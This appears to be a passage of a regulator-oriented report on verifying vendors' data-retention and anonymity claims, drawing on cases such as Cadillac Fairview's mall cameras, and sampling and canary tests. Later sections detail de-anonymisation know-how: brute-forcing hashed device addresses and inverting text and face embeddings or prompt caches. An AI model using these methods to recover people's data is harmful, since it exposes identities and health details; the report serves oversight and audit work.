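**Foreign vendors.** Even a company that accepts the law may keep its staff and servers abroad, where officers cannot enter. The GDPR and the AI Act both require many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. The regulator can send demands to the representative, but this does not give it anything to search. A local deployer or subsidiary can be more useful. Under the Irish Act, people in charge of premises must produce records that they have the "power to procure", so an Irish office that can download a log from California may have to produce it. Otherwise the regulator needs help from a counterpart in the vendor's home country.

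An order addressed only to Cadillac Fairview would have missed the embeddings on the server of its contractor, Mappedin. The GDPR covers suppliers that process data for someone else, and the Irish Act lets officers require information from "any person". Article 91 of the AI Act is narrower because it is aimed at the model's vendor. Before drafting an order, the regulator should check its list of companies that handle a request and name each one that holds information the regulator needs.

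Regulators can usually obtain evidence that contains trade secrets, but there may be limits on who else can see it. The European Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. When a vendor under investigation wants to see another company's confidential papers, the Commission can show them to named outside lawyers and experts who may not pass them on. Legal privilege restricts regulators more, because a company can normally withhold its lawyers' advice. Regulators should therefore ask for the facts behind an internal review as well as the review itself.

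**Technical staff.** A regulator with access to source code still needs someone who can read it. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, though they have to cover every major vendor. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have worked under contract for the vendor or a competitor in at least the previous 12 months. National authorities can ask for help from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, under rules published on EUR-Lex. An alert from the panel, approved by a simple majority, also allows the Commission to request information or evaluate a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

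### Supervision by cooperation

Many regulators would rather talk to vendors before a product comes out than investigate them afterwards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has the most experience of this with large technology companies, because many of them have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its work with AI companies from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily show the regulator a planned product, and it recommends changes before they process anyone's data or launch in Europe. This work is separate from its formal inquiries. The number of AI products it handles this way has risen sharply.

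There is a good case for regulators to review a system informally while it is still being designed. Changing a retention period in a design takes far less work than finding and deleting copies from a running service. Formal investigations are also slow. The Canadian regulators' findings on ChatGPT, published in May 2026, covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in use when the investigation began. A vendor's engineers may also speak more freely about an awkward design when they don't face the threat of a fine.

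But cooperation is a poor way to find out whether a statement is true, because the vendor decides whether to take part and has a large say in what it shows. Before launch there is no running service to inspect, so the regulator learns only about the design. The regulator may also become reluctant to find fault with a product it helped to shape. The Irish report is a regulator's account of its own program, so it is better evidence of how the program works than of how many problems the program missed.

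The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic support the same conclusion, since it had to use its formal powers anyway. Its decision to leave some developers out of the first requests is harder to defend. An informal conversation may have answered the same questions, but it leaves the Commission without formal answers that it could penalize if false.

A regulator can get most of the benefits of both early talks and formal demands. In the early talks, it can learn which systems exist, what the vendor calls them and who runs them, which helps it write a better formal demand. Shortly before launch, it can send a short binding request covering the few claims that customers will rely on, such as how long the vendor keeps chats and whether it trains on them. It should ask again a few months after launch, when it can compare the answers with real records.

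## Collecting evidence on site, from code and from network traffic

Regulators who can enter a company's offices also need to know what to copy there and what to compare it with. In the Cadillac Fairview investigation, the records that investigators copied contradicted the company's letters on several points. The joint report describes the order in which investigators discovered this, so other regulators can follow the same steps.

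### From a Reddit photo to five million embeddings

In July 2018 someone at Chinook Centre, a Cadillac Fairview mall in Calgary, photographed a screen displaying program code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The photo appeared on Reddit, and news outlets reported that the mall was using facial recognition. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners each opened an investigation, and in December they decided to work together.

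The commissioners began with written questions to Cadillac Fairview and two of its contractors. The company replied that the directories ran "facial detection software", which estimated age and gender in real time, and that it did not match faces against a database of known people. It also said the commissioners had no jurisdiction because the information was anonymous. Because the commissioners did not accept this, they went on to find evidence that it was wrong.

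The investigators then visited Cadillac Fairview's headquarters in Toronto, where they interviewed staff, watched a directory in operation and copied records from it. Their analysts found FaceNet in those records, along with the first signs of the embeddings and identifiers that the directories had been sending to Mappedin.

After this visit, the company submitted the engineering professor's report, which relied on a partial "snapshot" of the code. The report still mentioned FaceNet, which contradicted the company's claim that the software had no facial recognition capabilities. An overseer should read an expert's description of a system as closely as the conclusion, because the expert may have recorded a fact without seeing why it mattered.

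On the second visit, to Mappedin, the investigators interviewed staff, copied more records and obtained the whole database, with its 5,061,324 embeddings. The commissioners decided to examine how long the companies kept data only after finding the database, since nobody could give a reason for keeping it.

| What the company said | What the investigators found | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
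| The software cannot recognize faces | FaceNet, a face recognizer | Records from a directory, then the professor's report |
| It keeps only anonymous age and gender estimates | An embedding, identifiers, place and time for each face | Records from a directory, then Mappedin's database |
| It stopped using the software on July 31, 2018 | Records with times up to August 3 | Mappedin's servers |
| The server is decommissioned (Mappedin) | Easy to reactivate, with all the data on it | Mappedin's database server |

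The three extra days could have an innocent explanation, such as a few directories that somebody forgot to switch off. But finding the latest date in a database takes only a minute, and it is a good first check on any claim that a company has stopped doing something.

The commissioners' evidence was less useful to two shoppers who tried to bring a class action. The Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected their attempt in *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025). The judge admitted the commissioners' report as background but not as proof that its contents were true. The shoppers' technical expert had based his first report on the commissioners' report, without examining any source code, server logs or running system, so his account of how the software worked also failed as evidence. The company's expert had worked with the retained database, and the judge accepted his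 opinion that it was anonymous. Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, reported that the province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in August, and Booth (2026), in *BC Court Of Appeal*, reported that the appeal judges did not disturb the ruling on the commissioners' report.

A court may want the underlying evidence, so a regulator should keep it in a form that another expert can examine. Cadillac Fairview deleted the embeddings at the commissioners' request, except for data it needed for legal purposes. Without that exception, neither side's expert could have studied the embeddings.

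### The Wi-Fi data that the commissioners did not inspect

The same investigation covered the malls' Wi-Fi. Every phone's Wi-Fi hardware has a device address, which the malls' equipment could detect even if the owner never connected. Aislelabs, another contractor, used these addresses to count repeat visitors and estimate each phone's location in the mall. Both companies called the process anonymous because Aislelabs' software hashed the address before saving it.

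A hash function turns an input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but a good hash function is impractical to reverse. The commissioners' analysts confirmed that the algorithm was secure, but they relied on Aislelabs' description of it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada does not describe visiting Aislelabs or obtaining a copy of its code or database.

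A secure algorithm is not enough here, because there are too few possible addresses. Anyone who knows the algorithm can hash every address in turn until one of the results matches the stored string. A device address has 48 bits, so the number of possible addresses is

2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴

At 10¹⁰ hashes a second, trying all of them takes just under eight hours. That speed is realistic. Published benchmarks of the password-recovery program hashcat show a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, computing about 22 billion hashes a second with the common SHA-256 algorithm. At that rate, the card could finish in about three and a half hours.

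An attacker can usually narrow the search considerably, because the first half of a standard device address is a prefix that identifies the manufacturer, and most possible prefixes are unassigned. If 40,000 prefixes are in use, there are only about 6.7 × 10¹¹ addresses to try, which takes 67 seconds at 10¹⁰ addresses a second.

A secret key prevents this attack. The software combines each address with the key, a long random number, before hashing it. Someone who steals the database but not the key would have to guess the key too, and a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The company has the key, so it can still test any address. An overseer should therefore ask whether there is a key, who can use it and whether the company ever destroys old keys. The commissioners' report does not mention a key.

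The commissioners had other reasons for accepting that the data was anonymous. Aislelabs said it replaced each hash with a random identifier, so the location database did not contain the hashes. The locations were also coarse. Toronto Eaton Centre had 29 zones, each with several shops, and the data did not include anyone's movements to home or work. These reasons are better than the hashing, although the claim about random identifiers again relied on Aislelabs' word.

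Still, Aislelabs could apparently find a particular phone's records. It told the commissioners that people could opt out by entering their device address on a website, and that it then discarded any information already associated with the device, which must have required matching the address to its records. The data may have been anonymous to a thief or to Cadillac Fairview, but anyone at Aislelabs who knew a shopper's device address could probably have looked up that shopper's visits.

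The commissioners also changed their minds about shoppers who logged in to the Wi-Fi. At first they understood that Cadillac Fairview was linking these shoppers' accounts to their locations within the mall. After seeing the preliminary report, the company said it was not. Aislelabs confirmed this, saying its product offered the link as an option that nobody had activated. The commissioners may well have been right to accept this, but the company's account of the cameras had been wrong, as its contractor's database showed. They could have asked to see the Wi-Fi setting and its change history.

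### A vending machine nobody could examine

In February 2024 a snack machine at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, malfunctioned and displayed an error message naming the program "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe". Students complained to the province's privacy regulator and asked the university to remove the machines. The machines were gone by the end of March, and the university said all the data had been permanently deleted.

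The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) therefore relies on documents for its account of the software. The university supplied technical manuals, letters from two of the companies involved and a certificate signed by a director of a third. The investigator learned a surprising amount from these. The manuals included a sample input picture of photographic quality, although the university had argued that the machine's optical sensor was too crude to produce an identifiable picture, and Mars, which provided the machines, had stated in a letter that they could not capture imagery. The university also gave the sensor's resolution as at least 640 by 480 pixels, and the investigator found research suggesting that a face 20 pixels wide can be enough to identify someone.

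The manuals also showed that the machines counted people by comparing each video frame with the one before, so the software had to hold some frames in memory, at least briefly. The investigator concluded that the machines had collected personal information. Under Ontario law, information can count as collected even if it is not permanently recorded.

The paper evidence about what the companies kept was much weaker. The investigator found no evidence that they had retained any personal information after the initial, temporary capture of faces. But the machines uploaded data to a cloud service run by their manufacturer, Invenda, and the investigator's finding relied on the companies' account of what the uploads contained. The director's certificate came from Adaria, the vending company that the university had hired, and covered only data that Adaria possessed or controlled. In the mall case,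 the undisclosed embeddings were on a contractor's server.

The first version of the report also named the wrong software company. The university had hired Adaria, which got the machines from Mars. Mars had contracted with Invenda, which had installed another firm's face-detection software. The university misidentified that firm, and the regulator published the name. The firm objected, and the regulator issued a corrected report in August 2025. The findings stayed the same. A list of the programs installed on one machine would probably have prevented the mistake.

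A program's name can be a good reason to look inside it, but it does not show what the program does. The name "FaceEncoder" gave investigators a useful lead in the malls, but "FacialRecognition.App" was misleading. According to the university, that program only received data from the other firm's software, which the manuals describe as detecting faces and estimating age and gender.

### The Cineplex billboards

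In a similar case that is still open, the federal Privacy Commissioner is investigating cameras on advertising screens near Toronto's Union Station, according to Global News' *Canada’s privacy commissioner probing facial detection ads near Union Station* (2025). A Reddit post drew attention to the cameras in November 2025. Cineplex Digital Media, which owns the screens, said they only detected people and estimated their age and sex, that processing took milliseconds, and that the company stored no images or personal data.

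The Commissioner appears to have published no findings as of early December 2026. *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026), the annual report from June by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, does not mention the case among the closed investigations it describes.

Five days after the Reddit post, Cineplex completed the sale of the business to Creative Realities, an American company. In December, *Canada Opens Privacy Probe Into DooH Screens Near Toronto's Union Station* (Berkovich, 2025) reported that the screens were already operating under the new owner's brand. A sale like this can destroy evidence by accident, since the buyer may move the servers, replace the software and lose the people who understood it. The company's statement about storage resembles Cadillac Fairview's, and the obvious test is to copy what the screens send and what the server behind them holds.

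### Preserving and copying the records

An overseer should secure the evidence before asking detailed questions about it. At Waterloo, the regulator could have asked the university to switch off all 29 machines and keep one in a locked room. That would have stopped the collection just as well. For an online service, the equivalent is a snapshot of the relevant databases, plus the settings, the deployed code and a few days of logs.

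A good copy includes everything on a disk or in a database, because whoever selects the files also controls what the overseer can see. The investigator computes a hash of the copy as soon as it is made, and both sides record it. If anyone later changes even one character of the copy, the hash will no longer match. A matching hash therefore also rebuts accusations that the regulator's analysts altered the data. The analysts should work on a second copy.

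Large cloud systems are often too big to copy. In that case, the investigator can sit with one of the vendor's engineers, dictate the queries and record each query and its result. The best first step is to list every database, every table and the number of rows in each table. If the vendor exports the data without supervision and sends it later, nobody outside can tell whether the export left out a table.

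For the insurer's accident chatbot, a regulator would first secure the contractor's error logs, the list of stored police reports and the settings of every Anthropic account, because all of these can change within days.

### Comparing the fields with the statement

The investigator then lists every field in the stored records and notes which part of the vendor's statement, if any, covers it. In the malls, "anonymous age and gender estimates" covered some of the fields, but not the embedding or the identifiers. The investigator should ask what each uncovered field is for. If nobody knows, the company is probably collecting data it does not need.

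Deleting an account can also leave some fields in place. Loblaw, a Canadian grocery company, kept members' purchase histories after deleting their loyalty accounts. It had removed names and email addresses, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that this did not do enough to prevent members from being identified. A search for a deleted member's name would have found nothing, so an investigator also needs to know, and search for, the internal number that linked the account to the purchases.

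### Reading the code

Reading every line of a large program would take months, but inspectors can answer most questions about retention by reading a few parts of it. Programmers build software largely from other people's packages, called dependencies, and usually keep a list of them. Inspectors may find a face recognizer on the list for a product that supposedly only detects faces. In the mall case, the list might have revealed FaceNet, which Cadillac Fairview left out of its first description of the software.

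The investigator next searches for every place where the program writes to a disk, database or log, or sends something over a network. Data can outlast the processing at these points. For each one, the investigator works backwards through the code to see what the program saves or sends. Error handling deserves particular attention, because programmers often write it to log the whole input when something fails.

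The code also has to match the version that is running, since a vendor can easily hand over last month's version by mistake. If the vendor compiles the source in front of the investigator, using the same tools and settings, the hash of the result should match the hash of the program on the server. Many companies cannot reproduce the program exactly, because their tools insert dates or other details that vary between builds. The investigator can then fall back on the deployment log, which records who installed which version and when.

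Settings can matter as much as code. Aislelabs' product included an option to link accounts with locations, whether or not a customer used it. Someone who read only the code would have found this option and might have accused Cadillac Fairview of using it.

### Capturing network traffic

To see what a device sends out, an investigator connects it to the internet through a computer that records every message. Even when the messages are encrypted, the recording shows where they went, when and how large they were. Their size can suggest what they contain. For example, a mall directory needed ten numbers to report probabilities for eight age groups and two genders, and the embedding added 128 more. If each number takes about ten characters, including the embedding increases the message from about 100 characters to nearly 1,400, which is hard to explain if the directory is sending only age and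 gender.

To read the contents of the test device's traffic, the investigator can install a certificate on the device that lets the recording computer decrypt it. Some apps won't connect if their traffic is being decrypted, so the vendor has to supply a version that will. The recording should run for at least a few days, since a device may save data and upload it at night.

In South Korea, technical analysis helped to reveal that an app was sending data to a company its users did not know about. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission examined the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, soon after it launched there in January 2025, and found that it was communicating with an outside company. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, and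 information about their devices and networks, to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending prompts on April 10. The commission told DeepSeek to ensure that the prompts it had already sent were destroyed.

Traffic recorded on a phone shows where the phone sends a prompt, but not where the prompt goes after that. If DeepSeek's own servers had passed the prompts on, the phone's traffic would have shown nothing unusual. Similarly, a recording from a customer's phone would not show which AI company receives messages from the insurer's chatbot. To find that out, the regulator would need to record traffic leaving the contractor's server.

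### TikTok's correction about storage in China

Claims about where a company stores data are especially hard to check from outside. In 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store this data on servers in China, although staff there could access it remotely. In April 2025, TikTok corrected this, saying it had discovered in February that a limited amount of the data had been stored on Chinese servers. In May, the regulator fined TikTok €530 million over the transfers, and in July it opened a second inquiry into the storage.

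TikTok said its own monitoring had found the problem and it had since deleted the data. This is to its credit, but it also means the company made an inaccurate statement for years without noticing. Outsiders could not easily have caught the error, because a user's phone connects to a nearby server, and the phone's traffic does not show whether that server copies the data to another country.

An investigator can ask the vendor for a list of every storage system by country, then check it against data center bills and the rules for automatic copying. The investigator should also ask how the vendor knows its answer is true. "We searched the Chinese servers on this date, using this query" is much better evidence than "Our policy forbids it." A formal demand can also set a deadline for correcting an answer. TikTok took about two months to correct its answer after discovering it was wrong.

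### Planting canaries

A canary is a unique, made-up record that an investigator plants in a system in order to look for it later. Suppose the insurer's contractor says that it deletes messages within 30 days of a customer's request. The test might run like this:

1. The investigator opens several ordinary-looking accounts and gives each one an invented customer with a name that exists nowhere else.
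2. Each name enters the system by a different route. One goes into a chat message, another into an uploaded police report, and another into a message designed to cause an error.
3. The next day, the investigator searches the contractor's systems and confirms that the names are there.
4. The investigator deletes half of the accounts through the normal menu and leaves the others alone.
5. On day 32, the investigator searches again, including in logs, backups and suppliers' systems.

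The investigator needs the undeleted accounts to check that the search works. If the second search finds the undeleted names but not the deleted ones, deletion probably worked in the places searched. If it finds neither, the search may have failed. A plain text search can miss a name in a compressed or encrypted file, and it will miss an embedding. The investigator can check a vector store by computing the embedding of the planted text with the same model and looking for very close neighbors.

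Using a different name for each route lets an investigator tell which route retained the data. If only the name from the failed message survives, the fault is in the error log. An investigator can test a camera in a similar way by standing in front of it at a noted time and then looking for a record from that minute. This would have worked with the mall database, which stored the time and the camera for every face.

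The vendor's staff should not know which accounts are tests, or they could clean them up by hand. The investigator should also allow for exceptions in the vendor's statement. If the vendor has said that backups last another 30 days, a name in a backup on day 32 does not contradict it. (Finding out whether a planted record has affected a trained model requires other methods.)

A handful of canaries will usually reveal that a system never deletes something, but will often miss occasional failures. If deletion fails for 1% of accounts, 20 canaries have only an 18% chance of including a failure.

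### How many deleted records to check

To catch occasional failures, the investigator takes a random sample of real deletion requests and checks whether any of the data is still there. Suppose that deletion fails for a share p of requests. The chance that one randomly chosen request was handled properly is 1 − p, and the chance that all n requests in the sample were handled properly is

(1 − p)ⁿ

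For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, this must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, the result is 298.07, so the investigator has to check 299 records.

| Failure rate | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation of the sample size. The total number of deletion requests hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample, so 299 records are enough for a service with a hundred thousand requests or a hundred million.

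If all 299 records are gone, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The vendor may still fail to delete some data. On a service with ten million deletions, a failure rate of 0.5% would leave 50,000 people's data in place, and a sample of 299 would include none of it about 22% of the time. A single surviving record disproves "We delete everything within 30 days", unless one of the stated exceptions covers it. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, since with one failure in 299, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

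The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the search always finds surviving data. The investigator should draw the sample from the log of deletion requests, because a list of current accounts will not include the deleted ones, and the log should go back far enough to cover older versions of the software. If the vendor picks the records, or supplies only last month's, the 95% figure does not hold. If the search finds surviving data only 80% of the time, it will detect a 1% failure rate as 0.8%, so the sample has to grow from 299 to 373.

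Checks like these are also useful after an investigation. In January 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that Staples had resold returned laptops without fully removing the previous owners' data. The office had found similar problems in a 2011 audit, after which Staples promised to improve. This time the office recommended that an independent third party spot-check returned laptops, and Staples agreed. If one laptop in ten still held someone's data, checking 29 would probably turn up at least one.

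## Testing whether stored embeddings are anonymous

A company that stores embeddings will probably tell investigators that they are anonymous. Cadillac Fairview told CTV News that the five million items on its contractor's server "are not faces" but "sequences of numbers", which the software used to sort shoppers by age and gender. A computer may still be able to identify a person from a list of 128 numbers, even though nobody can see a face in it, and investigators can test whether this is possible.

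Besides linking and inversion, an embedding can reveal personal information through attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person, such as their age group or an illness, without identifying them.

A defense against inversion may do nothing to prevent linking, so each needs its own test.

### Linking a photograph to a record

Linking a stored embedding to a person requires only a photograph of them and the model that made the embedding, not a reconstruction of the face. The model must be the same trained version, because another version would give the same face unrelated numbers.

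The main obstacle to matching a photograph to one person's embedding is the number of embeddings from other people in the database. If a system wrongly matches a share r of pairs of different people, a search through N embeddings should produce about r × N false matches. The mall database held 5,061,324 embeddings, so searching it with a single photograph would return about 5,061 false matches at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 5 at a rate of 1 in a million.

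But each record also gave the mall and the time. The software ran in 12 malls for 62 days, from May 31 to July 31, 2018. If the 5,061,324 records were spread evenly, each mall produced about 6,800 a day, or roughly 590 an hour over about 11.5 opening hours.

| What the searcher has | Embeddings to search | False matches at 1 in 1,000 | False matches at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph | 5,061,324 | about 5,061 | about 5 |
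| A photograph, the mall and the day | about 6,800 | about 7 | about 0.007 |
| A photograph, the mall, the day and the hour | about 590 | about 0.6 | about 0.0006 |

These two rates are illustrations, not measurements of the mall software. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, tested a version of FaceNet on photographs of celebrities. At the threshold they chose, it matched 91.1% of pairs of the same person and 0.6% of pairs of different people. At that false-match rate, a search of the whole mall database would return about 30,000 strangers, and a search of one mall on one day would return about 41. A stricter threshold would return fewer strangers but miss more correct matches. These rates may not apply to the mall software, because it produced 128 numbers per face and their FaceNet produced 512.

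Much of the risk of identification therefore comes from the time and place stored with an embedding. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts reasoned similarly. They accepted that age and gender estimates would not be personal information on their own. The Canadian test is whether there is a "serious possibility" of identifying someone, and they found that the estimates exceeded that threshold when stored with an embedding, a location and a time.

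The results vary somewhat around the averages in the table. The software gave shoppers a new random identifier each time they left the camera's view and came back, so one person could have many records. Two matches for Anna a few minutes apart, at neighboring directories, are better evidence than one, but both could still belong to somebody who looks like her.

The commissioners and the judge in the shoppers' lawsuit disagreed about whether the database was anonymous. A linking test would have given them firmer evidence. An investigator could ask 30 mall employees for a photograph and the days they used a directory, then search the database for them on those days and, as a control, on days when they were away. Even if linking worked for only one person in ten, a test with 30 volunteers would have a 96% chance of linking at least one.

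Linking works on text as well. Anyone who suspects that a database contains a particular sentence can embed the sentence and look for a stored embedding that nearly matches. They can also test many guesses. If people ask a health chatbot "What are the symptoms of" followed by a disease, a list of 10,000 diseases covers most of what they might have asked, and embedding 10,000 short questions takes little time or money. Hashed device addresses have the same weakness, because there are few enough possible addresses to try them all.

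### From an embedding back to text

Inversion can recover text that nobody thought to guess. The best-known method is Vec2Text (Morris et al., 2023). The attacker embeds millions of public texts with the target model and trains two language models on the results. The first turns a stored embedding into a rough guess at the text. The program then embeds the guess, and the second model, the corrector, writes a better one using the stored embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the guess itself. The program repeats these two steps, often until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

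Suppose the hidden text is "Maria hurt her neck in a crash on Tuesday." The first guess might be "A woman was injured in a car accident." Its embedding would be close to the target embedding, and the corrector might use the remaining difference between them to add the neck injury, then the day, then the name.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the original experiments with the attack models that Morris's team had released. On passages of 32 tokens (about 24 words), the attack's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction and a wider search, it recovered 94% of the passages word for word, compared with 92% in the original study. It did much worse on longer text. With passages of about 81 tokens and an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 8% exactly, although it got many of the words right in the rest.

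They also found that an attack model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages, whereas the original study reported 60.9% with a model trained for that length. A vendor that tests with the wrong attack model could therefore honestly report that inversion fails.

With no special training, the same attack model recovered 36% of easy passwords exactly, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. Rates this high are surprising because embeddings are supposed to capture meaning, and a password has little.

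Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on embeddings from two commercial models, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral, and from an older open model, GTR-base. They tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, allowing five rounds of correction. The table gives the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing.

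| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many complaints are likely to cite the 47.4% figure, but it has limits. The health texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "doctor" or "vaccine", not patients' records. Many probably followed a pattern like "What are the symptoms of...", which makes them easier to complete. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with the wrong embeddings, or with none, so it is unknown how much of the success came from the language model's guessing. They trained each attack once, tested only English, and did not count how often names, numbers or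 diagnoses came back. They also caution against using the table to rank the models' privacy, because another attack might rank them differently.

The actual risk could be higher because of some of these limits. In the 2025 reproduction, more rounds of correction and a wider search improved text recovery considerably. The result already casts serious doubt on a vendor's claim that its stored embeddings of short health questions are anonymous, but it is nearly useless for estimating the risk for long clinical notes.

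Training the attack against the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a university laboratory could easily provide.

### Attacks that need less

Vec2Text needs many texts paired with their embeddings. An attacker who can query the model can make these pairs, but a vendor might argue that no outsider can query it. Newer attacks weaken that argument. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) summarize several in *Embedding Inference Attack*.

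ALGEN, from 2025, works by alignment. The attacker trains a text generator on embeddings from a model of their own, using public text. They then look for a matrix W that converts the vendor's embeddings into their own model's. For texts whose embedding is known in both models, eᵢ in the vendor's and aᵢ in the attacker's, a standard way to find W is to minimize

Σ ‖W eᵢ − aᵢ‖²

Fitting one matrix, W, takes far fewer examples than training a language model. The attacker can then multiply any stolen embedding by W and pass the result to their generator.

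TEIA, from 2024, needs no access to the vendor's model if the attacker has a small leaked set of texts with their embeddings. Its results are less accurate. On one set of OpenAI embeddings, it scored 0.22 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked pairs or advance training, but it has to query the vendor's model during the attack. All the attacks in the summary need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs, so a vendor that has kept both secret is better protected against them.

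Keeping the model's name secret offers limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues show how an outsider can identify the model behind a search system. The attacker sends a query, notes which documents come back, and runs the same query through each candidate model on a copy of the documents. The attacker then rules out any candidate that retrieves a different set. Odd queries, such as a string of random letters, can separate the candidates especially well. They assume that the documents are public and that the right model is among the candidates.

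### Reconstructing a face

Face embeddings are easier to invert than text embeddings. Prabhakar and colleagues trained an image generator to produce a face from its embedding, using public photographs paired with their FaceNet embeddings. They then gave it the embeddings of 1,000 people from each of three collections, none of whom were in its training data. FaceNet accepted the reconstruction as the same person in 99.9% to 100% of cases. It would have accepted a random stranger's photograph only about 1% of the time.

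The attacker in this experiment could query the same FaceNet model and had a large collection of public faces. Both conditions would be easy to meet with a public model. Training the image generator took about ten hours. Three older attacks had success rates between 85% and 99.8% on the same kind of embedding.

A reconstruction counts as successful here if FaceNet could not distinguish it from the original. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and someone who knows the person might not recognize an image that passes this test. The successful reconstructions did look similar to the originals, but a regulator who wants to know whether people could recognize them should show them to people. A second face recognizer that had no part in the training is also worth trying. If it also matches the reconstruction to the original, a stranger could put the reconstructed face into an ordinary face-search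 engine and get a name.

### Inferring attributes

An embedding can reveal a sensitive attribute even when linking and inversion both fail. An attacker can embed texts or faces for which they already know the attribute, train a classifier to predict it from those embeddings, and then run the classifier on the stored embeddings. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2018 that inferred demographic information from text embeddings in this way.

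Nobody would need such an attack to get age and gender estimates from the mall database, which stored them next to each embedding. The insurer's accident chatbot would be a better example if its contractor kept embeddings of customers' messages so that staff could find similar claims. A classifier might identify which embeddings came from messages that mention a head injury. If the records also include a claim number, the contractor effectively has a list of people with head injuries, even if nobody can reconstruct the messages.

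The accuracy of such a classifier means little without a baseline. If 95% of messages mention no head injury, a program that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. The overseer should ask how many of the messages that mention a head injury the classifier found, and how many of the messages it flagged don't mention one.

### Activations and caches

A language model also produces a list of numbers for each token at each layer as it processes a prompt. These activations can end up in a cache or a research log, and a vendor may say that they are not text.

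In 2025 Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models of the usual design are almost always injective, meaning that two different prompts do not produce the same activations, so in principle the activations determine the prompt. The team compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same activations. They also published an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations.

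An attacker with a language model's weights can recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time, because the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the ones before it. The attacker tries tokens in the first position until the activations match, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 100, this takes at most 5 million tries, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Injectivity alone would not make this attack possible, since a good hash function also produces no collisions in practice and nobody can reverse it.

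The result is narrower than its headline. The attacker needs the activations themselves, not just the model's ordinary replies, and the step-by-step search needs them for every position. The attacker also needs to compute activations for trial prompts, which normally requires the weights. The proof assumes exact activations, but real systems round them. Heavy rounding or added noise could make two prompts indistinguishable, although a vendor would have to demonstrate that.

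None of these conditions helps a vendor describing its own cache, because the vendor has the weights. In the usual design, the first layer of a prompt cache is even easier to read than the activations in later layers. Each entry depends only on a token and its position, so the vendor could compute the entry for every token in the vocabulary and match the results against its stored entries. An overseer should therefore treat a prompt cache as a copy of the prompt and check whether it is protected by encryption and a short retention period.

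### Defenses, and how they have held up

The simplest defense for text is to add a little random noise to each number in the embedding before storing it. Similar texts stay near each other, so search still works, but the corrector in Vec2Text can no longer reliably recover the original text. Seputis and Langerak confirmed that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave the best balance between search quality and privacy.

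Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) greatly weakened this defense in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* by training a program to remove part of the noise before inversion. The program learned from noisy embeddings alone. They scored each attack on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original. On GTR-base, Vec2Text scored 62.5 out of 100 without noise and 13.5 with it. Retraining Vec2Text on noisy embeddings raised the score only to 19.2. The new attack scored 48.8, or 78% of Vec2Text's score without noise, and still scored 39.7 when the noise was doubled to 0.02.

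The attacker has to know roughly how much noise the system adds, but can estimate this by embedding one text ten times and measuring how much the results vary. These tests used passages cut to 32 tokens, so they do not show that long documents are equally exposed. A vendor can also undermine the defense by accident if its software embeds the same document every night with fresh noise and keeps all the versions, because anyone can then average them. Averaging ten versions cuts the noise by a factor of about three.

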